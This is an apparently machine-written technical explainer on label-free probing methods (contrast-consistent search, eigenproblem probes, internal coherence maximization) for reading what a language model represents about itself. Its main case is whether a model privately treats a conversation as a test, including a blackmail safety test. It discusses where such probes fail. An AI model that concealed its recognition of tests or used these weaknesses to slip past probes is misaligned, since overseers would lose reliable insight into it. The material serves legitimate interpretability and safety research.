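# Finding What a Language Model Represents About Itself Without Labels: Contrast-Consistent Search and Related Methods

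## The question: what a network represents about itself, as opposed to what the assistant says

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which can carry information that never appears in the model's answer. Several methods find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Some of these methods are label-free (or unsupervised), meaning that they don't need examples labeled true or false. They rely instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers have mostly applied such methods to facts about the world, such as whether cats are mammals. A less explored use is to find what a network represents about itself, such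 as who made it, how it was trained, where it is being used, and whether the current conversation is a test.

Suppose an investigator asks a chat model whether the current conversation is a test, and the model answers that it cannot tell. That answer may be accurate, or it may be a stock reply learned in training that the model would give whether or not the network had detected signs of a test. Rephrasing the question does not help much, because training may have shaped the new reply in the same way. The investigator therefore examines the activations to see whether the network represents an answer that the model does not give.

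Something close to this happened when Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it, and also that Kyle is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned suspecting that the scenario was staged. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated the activations into English by training one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the blackmail test, the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method uses no labels, though it is not CCS. Its descriptions get checkable details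 wrong at a substantial rate, so a single phrase like this is a lead to follow up.

Models often appear to say nothing about being tested. Evaluation awareness means that a model represents, or says, that a conversation is a test rather than real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark to each of six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Another model, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Yet a simple classifier on the activations could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across prompts, the classifier's scores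 barely correlated with the judge's, and in four of the six models, scores from a random direction correlated with the judge's at least as well. Low correlations are partly to be expected when so few outputs mention a test, but the classifier may also have been measuring something other than a suspicion of being tested. Heidari and colleagues built the classifier from 16 labelled pairs of prompts, so their result is not label-free.

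### Activations, probes and truth directions

When a network reads the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", each layer computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers usually take the vector at the last token, since by then the network has read everything. Call it φ(x), where x is the text. A probe is a small classifier that somebody fits to these vectors while leaving the network itself unchanged. In the usual linear form it computes

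p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so that p(x) can serve as a probability. The vector θ gives a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text's activations are. If true statements are further along θ than false ones, θ is a truth direction.

With labels, one easy way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. This gives a mean-difference probe, and Heidari and colleagues built theirs this way, using "real user" and "AI evaluator" prompts in place of true and false statements. CCS works without labels on contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It looks for a probe that gives the two versions confident probabilities that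 sum to one.

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read some property from the activations, but not that the property is the one the investigator had in mind or that the network uses it.

### The assistant and the network behind it

The "I" in a chat model's answers refers to a character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict a vast body of text. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing. The paper leaves open whether anything outside that character has agency.

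The distinction needed here requires only that the weights can hold information the character does not state. This is easy to accept for characters other than the assistant. A network that writes lines for a physician of 1750 will have him blame fevers on bad air, and the same weights will complete a modern textbook correctly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether what a persona with a historically different worldview says differs from what the model internally treats as true. The assistant persona is harder to study because it is modern, well informed and mostly right, so its statements match the network's information on almost everything. There is more room for them to differ when the subject is the model itself, because a developer may well train in particular answers about the model's origin or inner life, and those answers need not depend on anything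 else the network has learned.

Calling what the network represents "knowledge" takes some care. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set aside the debate over whether language models know or believe anything. They focus on whether something in the weights causes the model to make consistently successful predictions. In this sense, a network knows about tests if something in its weights picks out test-like conversations and so helps it predict how they continue.

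The definition fits self-relevant facts less well than facts about cats because it covers only correct information. An investigator would also want to know if a network had mistaken a real user for an examiner. "Belief" is a better word for this wider notion, and its conditions are stricter. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, adopt four conditions from Herrmann and Levinstein. A representation counts as a belief if it is accurate where one would expect the model to be right, stays consistent when the wording changes, works across subjects, and guides what the model outputs.

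The definition above also creates a particular problem for chat models. They are trained to produce what the Assistant would say, so "the Assistant will say that it cannot tell" counts as something the network knows very well. A probe could detect this knowledge with perfect accuracy, and the investigator would still learn nothing about the test.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

This difficulty is a variant of an older one, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A predictor in the system takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people judge to be good. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake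 or tamper with the camera while the predicted footage still looks fine. But a predictor that gets the footage right in such a case must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem is how to get that information out of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenarios, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's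 location and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

In the simple scenarios, a person would reach the correct conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical training loss, and nothing in the data favours the translator. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it copies the mistakes. The reporters give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when a reporter is needed.

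For facts about the model itself, the assistant persona takes the place of the human observer in the SmartVault example. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track what the network represents as true or what the Assistant would assert. The two agree on mammals and capital cities, so good results there do not show which one the direction tracks. The analogy is imperfect because the human observer goes wrong only for lack of information. Training can push the Assistant's answer away from what the network represents as true even on an easy question, such as who made the model. The Assistant's answer can also be correct, in which case there is no discrepancy to find.

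A truth direction could also follow beliefs other than the persona's. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps to predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs will be about as consistent under negation as the truth is. People also write a lot about AI systems on the internet, so a truth direction could follow what people generally believe about chatbots.

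### Three kinds of self-relevant proposition

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because facts about it are straightforward. They concern the outside world, not what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Some propositions about a model are just as straightforward, but others are far from it. It helps to sort these propositions by what makes them true and by who, if anyone, can tell whether they are true.

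| Kind | Example | Does the answer change between conversations? | Who can say what is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing facts: maker, training, deployment | "Company X trained you" | Not for maker and training; deployment can differ from one customer to another | The developer, and outsiders as far as the developer has published the facts |
| The present situation | "This conversation is a test" | Yes | Whoever set up the conversation |
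| The model's nature, knowledge and conduct | "You have subjective experiences"; "You know how to assemble a firearm" | Usually not | Nobody, for experience; for knowledge and conduct, experiments can often decide |

The wording of a question can move it from one row to another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which trains probes on labelled data, uses two similar-looking sets of questions. One contains "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and the other shows the model a prompt and asks whether the prompt more likely comes from testing or from deployment. The second question is about where the text came from, while the first is partly about awareness. A model trained to deny that it is aware of anything might therefore answer "No" to the first in the middle of an obvious test.

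### Why labels help less than they seem to

To study what a network represents about its present situation, an evaluator can label a thousand test prompts and a thousand prompts from real users, then train an ordinary supervised probe on them. But these labels record whether each conversation is actually a test, and the question is whether the network takes it to be one.

If a test is disguised so well that the network treats it as real use, its label is still "test". A probe that correctly read the network's belief would be marked wrong, and training would push it towards some other trace of the test that has nothing to do with belief. The reverse happens when a student pastes an exam question into an everyday chat and the network takes it for a test. The label for the truth and the label for the belief presumably match in obvious cases, much as the two reporters agree in the simple SmartVault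 scenarios, but they differ in the cases where the question matters.

Even where the two labels coincide, a supervised probe may learn something shallower than either. Benchmark questions tend to share a layout that real requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) controls for this by rewriting the format of prompts, and its results suggest that probes trained on test and real-use labels respond more to the layout than to the purpose of the conversation. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that a network represents being in a test. The experiments cover only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they do not show that larger networks lack such a representation. The objection applies only partly to the result of Heidari and colleagues. They derived their direction from short sentences that announce a real user or an AI evaluator, which have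 no benchmark layout, but they tested it on benchmark prompts and real chats, which differ in much besides their purpose.

Labels for a model's beliefs would solve the problem, but nobody has them. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what people think the model knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem with Opus 4.6. They knew which transcripts were tests but had no ground truth for whether the model believed it was being tested. They therefore changed the inputs in ways that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, for instance by making a scenario more realistic, and found that the readout moved as predicted. This is reasonable evidence, though it depends on the experimenters' judgment of what a network would find convincing.

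Another approach is to train probes on questions where the truth and the model's belief are unlikely to differ. Kaiser and Enderby train labelled probes on questions such as whether humans can get bruises, and discard any question on which the model gives the correct answer a probability below one half. For the remaining questions, the correct answer is a reasonable proxy for what the model believes. They then apply the probes to questions about the model's sentience, where no such proxy is available. They write that whether language models are sentient "has no empirical answer", but that one can in principle test whether a model functionally believes itself to be sentient. The test depends on probes trained on questions like the one about bruises also working on questions about subjective experience, and no set of correct answers exists to check whether they do.

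Label-free methods are attractive because they are not trained on the investigator's opinion about whether a conversation is a test or whether a model is sentient, so they cannot return that opinion in place of what the network represents. But their training also doesn't specify which feature the investigator is looking for. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, CCS and similar methods tended to find whichever feature stood out most strongly in the activations. When the proposition is about the model itself, that feature may well be the Assistant's stated view.

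## How a truth direction is found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe with an objective based on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The probe learns only from pairs of activation vectors, without the correct answers or the network's own output.

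### From questions to pairs of vectors

The investigator starts with a list of yes-no questions, q₁ to qₙ, and turns each one into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?" the pair is

x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes"

x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No"

Other pairs of answers work as long as the two exclude each other. For film reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." was positive or negative, and ended one text with "positive" and the other with "negative". A statement can also replace the question. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) pairs "Cats are mammals. Yes." with "Cats are mammals. No."

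The network reads both texts, and the investigator records the activations at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These vectors differ in at least two ways. One comes from a text that ends in "Yes" and the other from a text that ends in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in wording is likely to be larger. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract from each vector the average of its own group:

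φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages over all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts. Subtracting them gives both groups the same centre, so the final word no longer splits them into two clusters. The difference between true and false answers should remain as long as "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" is right for every question, the subtraction may remove that difference along with the effect of the word, which is a problem for fixed facts such as who made a model.

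### The probe and its loss

The probe has the usual linear form, applied to the centred vectors:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Write p⁺ for its output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. If these are probabilities that the texts are true, they should add up to one. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe could satisfy it perfectly by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss makes that expensive by squaring the smaller of the two probabilities:

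L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

This term also has a trivial solution, assigning 0 to everything, but the consistency loss rules that out. CCS adds the two terms, averages the sum over all n pairs, and adjusts θ and b by gradient descent to minimize the result. Burns and colleagues ran this ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

After training there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They need not agree exactly, so the method averages them:

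p̃(q) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The table compares this with other outputs.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
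| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An undecided probe has five times the loss of one that leans firmly either way, so training pushes the probe towards a firm answer even where the network has none. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this kind of overconfidence in Llama 3.1 70B. They mixed solutions to maths problems, which are right or wrong, with normative political claims, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give the political claims middling scores, but CCS and the other label-free methods they tried were about as confident on the politics as on the maths. A confident score on a proposition about the network itself is therefore poor evidence that the network has a view on it.

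The averaged answer exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ is an increasing function, this happens exactly when

θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0

The constant b cancels, so the decision depends only on the difference between the two vectors. CCS therefore compares the two halves of a pair and may do badly on a single text. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, plotted the activations of a small T5 model and found that the boundary where the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. An investigator testing whether a network represents a conversation as a test should run both versions of the proposition.

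### Which end of the direction means "true"

In the table, the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 have the same loss as 0.2 and 0.9 but give opposite answers, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. If the question is "Is this conversation a test?", one probe indicates that the network represents the conversation as a test, and the other indicates that it represents the conversation as deployment.

Replacing θ and b with −θ and −b turns every probe output p into 1 − p. The pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer goes from 0.85 to 0.15. With the confidence loss above, the total loss changes from 0.05 to 0.02, but this change has nothing to do with truth and disappears when the two probabilities sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric confidence loss, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so a probe and its reverse always have exactly the same loss.

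A probe with the wrong sign would classify "cats are mammals" as false, which is an obvious mistake. The same mistake could easily go unnoticed with self-relevant propositions. For example, the probe could perfectly separate conversations the network represents as tests from those it represents as real use but swap the labels, and either labeling would look plausible.

Researchers usually use labels to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues score each test set both ways and keep the better accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues keep the orientation with the higher AUROC. This takes only one bit of information from the labels and is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a direction separates true from false at all, but it can't be done when nobody knows the answers. It also raises the accuracy expected by chance, since an arbitrary direction will tend to score above 50% when the better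 orientation is kept. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* recommends random probes as the baseline for this reason. Labels can also influence the choice of layer, even when the probe itself is fitted without them. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS had done best on an unmodified set of maths problems.

The investigator can also use anchor facts, which are questions with known answers, such as the one about cats. The investigator runs the probe on these questions, chooses the sign that gets them right, and then reads the probe's answers about the model itself. Canavan and colleagues use a similar approach in one of their hybrid methods. It combines the CCS loss with an ordinary labelled loss on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They wanted to steer the probe away from irrelevant features, but the labelled statements also settle the sign.

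Anchors work only if the same end of the direction means "true" for both the anchors and the propositions of interest. Burns and colleagues found that a probe fitted on one dataset usually worked on others, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". This is encouraging, but they chose the better sign for each test set, so their results show that the direction carries over but not whether the same end still means "true".

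Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts the statements x and x′ at opposite ends. One of them is true and the other false, so "x and x′" must be false and "x or x′" must be true. The end where the probe puts "x and x′" is therefore the false end. This works because swapping true and false everywhere would turn "and" into "or" but leave negation unchanged. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

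The trick works only if the probe can handle compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences* tests this with answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, joined by "and" or "or". On Llama 2 70B, probes fitted on simple answers were 75.9% accurate on simple answers, 74.8% on conjunctions and 63.8% on disjunctions. Random probes got 60.2%, 58.4% and 56.4%, and labelled probes got at least 97% on each. Results on Llama 3 70B were similar. Conjunctions therefore look usable, and disjunctions much less so. The random probes all scored above 50%, which suggests that here, too, accuracy was calculated using whichever sign did better on each test set. If so, the figures do not show at which end of the direction the false conjunctions land. An investigator only needs to find out which end means "true" and can take a vote over hundreds of conjunctions, but the vote will not help if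 most of the errors are in the same direction.

All of these methods determine which end of a direction to label "true" and which to label "false", but they don't establish what the direction represents. A direction that tracks what the Assistant would assert, rather than what is true, also puts contradictions at the "false" end. Farquhar and colleagues prove that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

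### The original results and their conditions

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading questions and common sense, but none included questions about the model itself. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with the two answers equally common.

The main baseline was zero-shot answering, which takes whichever answer the model assigns a higher probability. Some models favor one answer regardless of the question, so the calibrated version moves the threshold until both answers come up equally often. A logistic regression probe trained on the labels served as a ceiling.

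| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The results are from 2022, and the models are now very old. GPT-J is the only one of the six that works like current chat models, predicting text one token at a time from left to right. On GPT-J, CCS reached 61.7%, compared with 78.1% for the labelled probe. People at the time were impressed that a method that used neither labels nor model outputs could beat the model's own answers at all.

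One experiment bears more directly on the difference between a model's output and what its network represents. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The network may still have represented the correct answers while its output became less accurate. However, a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may simply have come from the prefix being unfamiliar text. CCS held up in the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, but in the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test a model that was actively lying.

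"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" states that CCS requires a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and actually does so while reading it. The paper adds that it is not clear when these two conditions hold. The second is easy to overlook for self-relevant propositions. A network might have enough information to work out that a conversation is a test without ever doing so, because the task doesn't require it. A failed search would then be weak evidence about what the network could have inferred. The question "Is this conversation a test?" might also prompt the network to consider the matter for the first time, in which case a successful search would reveal little about what the network represented before the question.

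### Principal components and bimodal search

Since the CCS decision depends only on the difference between the two halves of a pair, one can look at the differences directly:

cᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻)

The two texts differ in little except which one is true, so truth should account for much of the variation among these vectors. Burns and colleagues tried two methods based on this idea. The simpler one finds the top principal component, the direction along which the cᵢ vary most, and sorts the questions by whether their cᵢ has a positive or negative projection onto it. Its mean accuracy was 70.1%, slightly below the 71.2% of CCS.

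High variance is an imperfect guide, because a network can scale up a direction in one layer and scale it back down in the next without any change in its behaviour. The other method, bimodal salience search, therefore looks for a direction on which the differences form two tight clusters, whatever their scale. It minimises

L(θ) = [var(θ·cᵢ | θ·cᵢ < 0) + var(θ·cᵢ | θ·cᵢ ≥ 0)] / var(θ·cᵢ)

where the numerator measures the spread within each cluster and the denominator the spread overall. This method reached 70.2%.

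*Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* concludes from such comparisons that the pairs account for almost all of the method's success and the particular loss function for very little. If that is right, an investigator studying what a model represents about itself should put most of the effort into writing the propositions.

### Contrast as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, fitted CCS to the activations of Llama-2-7b on nine datasets, using 30 random starting points for each. On simple statements about cities, CCS was 99% accurate from every starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the starting point.

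Schouten and Bloem then removed one term of the loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS normally did well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. This is surprising, because consistency under negation is the property that supposedly singles out truth, and the confidence loss was only meant to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. When they blocked that solution by other means, accuracy hardly recovered, so the confidence loss must have some other effect.

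Their explanation is that a probe can output probabilities near 0 or 1 only if θ · φ̃(x) is large in magnitude, which is easiest along directions where the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore favours high-variance directions. This is partly useful, because along a direction where the activations barely vary, the probe gives every text a probability of about 0.5, which makes every pair trivially consistent. But the loss favours high-variance directions even when the feature of interest varies little, which helps explain why CCS tends to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

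Schouten and Bloem propose to ask for consistency relative to the variance along a direction. Let X₊ be the matrix whose rows are the centred "Yes" vectors, and X₋ the matching matrix of "No" vectors. Along a good truth direction the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, so they cancel in the sum X₊ + X₋ and reinforce each other in the difference X₊ − X₋. Taking the variance of the difference and subtracting the variance that was there to begin with leaves only the cross terms, and the problem becomes

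−(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊) v = λ v

The solutions v are eigenvectors, and standard software finds all of them at once without a random start. For a v of length one, the eigenvalue is

λ = −2 Σᵢ (v · φ̃(xᵢ⁺)) (v · φ̃(xᵢ⁻))

so it is large when the halves of many pairs lie far out on opposite sides. The eigenvector with the largest λ takes the place of the CCS direction. Where CCS is reliable this matches it almost exactly, and elsewhere it mostly falls somewhere between the best and worst CCS runs. It does not settle the sign, because −v solves the equation with the same eigenvalue.

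The correction for variance matters in practice. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, the top principal component was 51% accurate on the statements about cities, while the direction found by solving the eigenproblem was 99% accurate. The second principal component captured truth with 97% accuracy, but something other than truth varied more.

The eigenvalues also help show whether the pairs differ in only one respect. If they do, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. On COPA, a dataset about likely causes and effects, two were much larger, and the direction with the largest eigenvalue predicted the right answer no better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along that direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For example, the options after "A man cut in front of me in the long line"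 were "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him", which differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

Researchers can also use the same technique to look for several features deliberately. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, naming the right or the wrong country, with and without "not". The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the country was the right one regardless of "not", and the third tracked polarity, meaning whether the statement contained "not".

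For self-relevant propositions, several large eigenvalues would suggest that the pairs differ in more than one way. A single large eigenvalue would be less informative, since it could reflect the Assistant's stated view as easily as the truth.

### Internal coherence maximization

A more recent label-free method does without a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. For a dataset D of statements xᵢ with provisional labels yᵢ, the score is

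U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how much probability the model assigns to each label when given all the others as examples. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "True". α sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of statements. One pair consists of the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse claim. The other pair compares hacking unit tests with writing correct code in the same way. Consistency requires one "True" in each pair. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well because both labels fit the model's idea of harmlessness, so each helps predict the other.

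There are too many possible labellings to check them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if it doesn't, which helps it escape from poor early guesses. The probability of keeping a change that doesn't raise the score shrinks as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the labels.

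They report large gains over CCS: 77.0% against 67.0% on GSM8K (whether a solution to a maths problem is correct), 90.9% against 63.0% on TruthfulQA, and 68.0% against 53.0% on Alpaca (which of two replies is more helpful and harmless). The comparison favours CCS because they used the test labels to choose its best layer and better sign, but it is also uneven because it compares a fine-tuned model with a linear probe.

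In a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got close to ICM's results with much simpler procedures, such as feeding the model's own answers back to it as examples. They also found a possible leak in the TruthfulQA experiment. The consistency check used information about which answers to a question share the same correct label, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of several doubtful ones. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A probe they built on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS. Much of ICM's advantage may therefore come from prompting and fine-tuning, with mutual predictability adding less than the main results suggest.

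Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun, labeled that one as better, and asked Llama 70B which poem was better without mentioning this preference. ICM did no better than chance. The model could presumably distinguish the poems that mention the sun, but nothing indicated that mentioning it made a poem better. ICM returns the model's own most coherent interpretation of a question, so if a question about the model itself is vague, the labels could be coherent but answer a different question from the one the investigator meant.

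ICM has further limitations when used on self-relevant propositions. Anthropic notes in its summary of the method that ICM does not work with long inputs, because the examples have to fit into the prompt together, and conversations that might be tests are often long. Wen and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by fine-tuning on batches of examples. A more basic problem is that ICM relies on the probability the model gives to the words "True" and "False". This avoids the sign problem, since the model has already learned what the words mean, but it also ties the method to the model's output. Most of the experiments use pretrained models that have not yet learned to play the Assistant, and such models cannot contain information about training they have not had. Applied to a finished chat model, ICM would collect the answers that the Assistant tends to give.

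## Writing self-relevant propositions a label-free method can use

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on hundreds of questions at a time, and "Yes" was the correct answer to half of them. An investigator can write down perhaps only a few dozen facts about a model's maker, training and deployment. These propositions all concern one subject, and they all contain "you" or "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. Their truth also doesn't vary within a conversation. If Company A made the model, "Company A made you" stays true throughout.

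The small number of propositions matters because activations have thousands of dimensions (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Thirty propositions give sixty vectors, and in a space that large some direction will separate them into almost any "true" and "false" groups with a CCS loss close to zero. A low loss on a short list is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything. Rewording each fact twenty times gives more vectors without adding facts, so a fair test has to hold out all the wordings of a fact together.

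### What subtracting the average does to a list of true facts

The lack of variation in truth is the more serious problem. To see why, write the activations of a contrast pair as a sum of three parts. Let yᵢ be 1 if proposition i is true and −1 if it is false:

φ(xᵢ⁺) = cᵢ + w + yᵢ t

φ(xᵢ⁻) = cᵢ − w − yᵢ t

Here cᵢ is the content both texts share, w is the effect of the word "Yes" rather than "No", and t is the effect of the whole text being true. The last term changes sign between the two lines because the "No" text is true exactly when the proposition is false.

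CCS subtracts from each vector the average of its group. Writing c̄ and ȳ for the averages of cᵢ and yᵢ, this leaves

φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = (cᵢ − c̄) + (yᵢ − ȳ) t

φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = (cᵢ − c̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ) t

The subtraction removes the effect of the answer word, as intended, but it also changes the truth term, which now has the factor yᵢ − ȳ. If a fraction p of the propositions is true, then ȳ = 2p − 1, and the variance of this factor is 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

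| Share true (p) | Factor for a true item | Factor for a false item | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | none in the list | 0 |

At p = 0.9, the true items are so close to zero that a little noise puts them on the wrong side. At p = 1, the truth term vanishes, so the probe can only pick up something else that varies.

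CCS answers "Yes" to an item when θ · [φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻)] is positive. This quantity averages exactly zero over the list on which the averages were computed, so if CCS answers "Yes" to some items on that list, it must answer "No" to others. Given a list of thirty true facts about a model, it cannot answer "Yes" to all thirty, however clearly the network represents them.

Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced training sets on Llama 3.1 8B by varying the share of correct solutions to maths problems from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and the principal-component method were much worse at ranking correct test solutions above incorrect ones than after balanced training, as the formula predicts. When every solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as after balanced training. This is surprising, because the formula gives a variance of zero in that case too.

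The formula's error may be its assumption that the truth term has the same size for every item. If some solutions are more obviously wrong than others, subtracting the average leaves those differences along t. Correct solutions may vary less. This is only a guess, but it would mean that a list of true facts about a model keeps some truth signal if the network's confidence varies across them. The method would then classify the least certain facts as "false".

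A second experiment used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

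### Why adding "not" is not enough

Adding the negation of every fact makes half the list true and half false, but it also makes truth coincide with polarity. Every true item, such as "Company A made you", is affirmative, and every false one, such as "Company A did not make you", contains "not".

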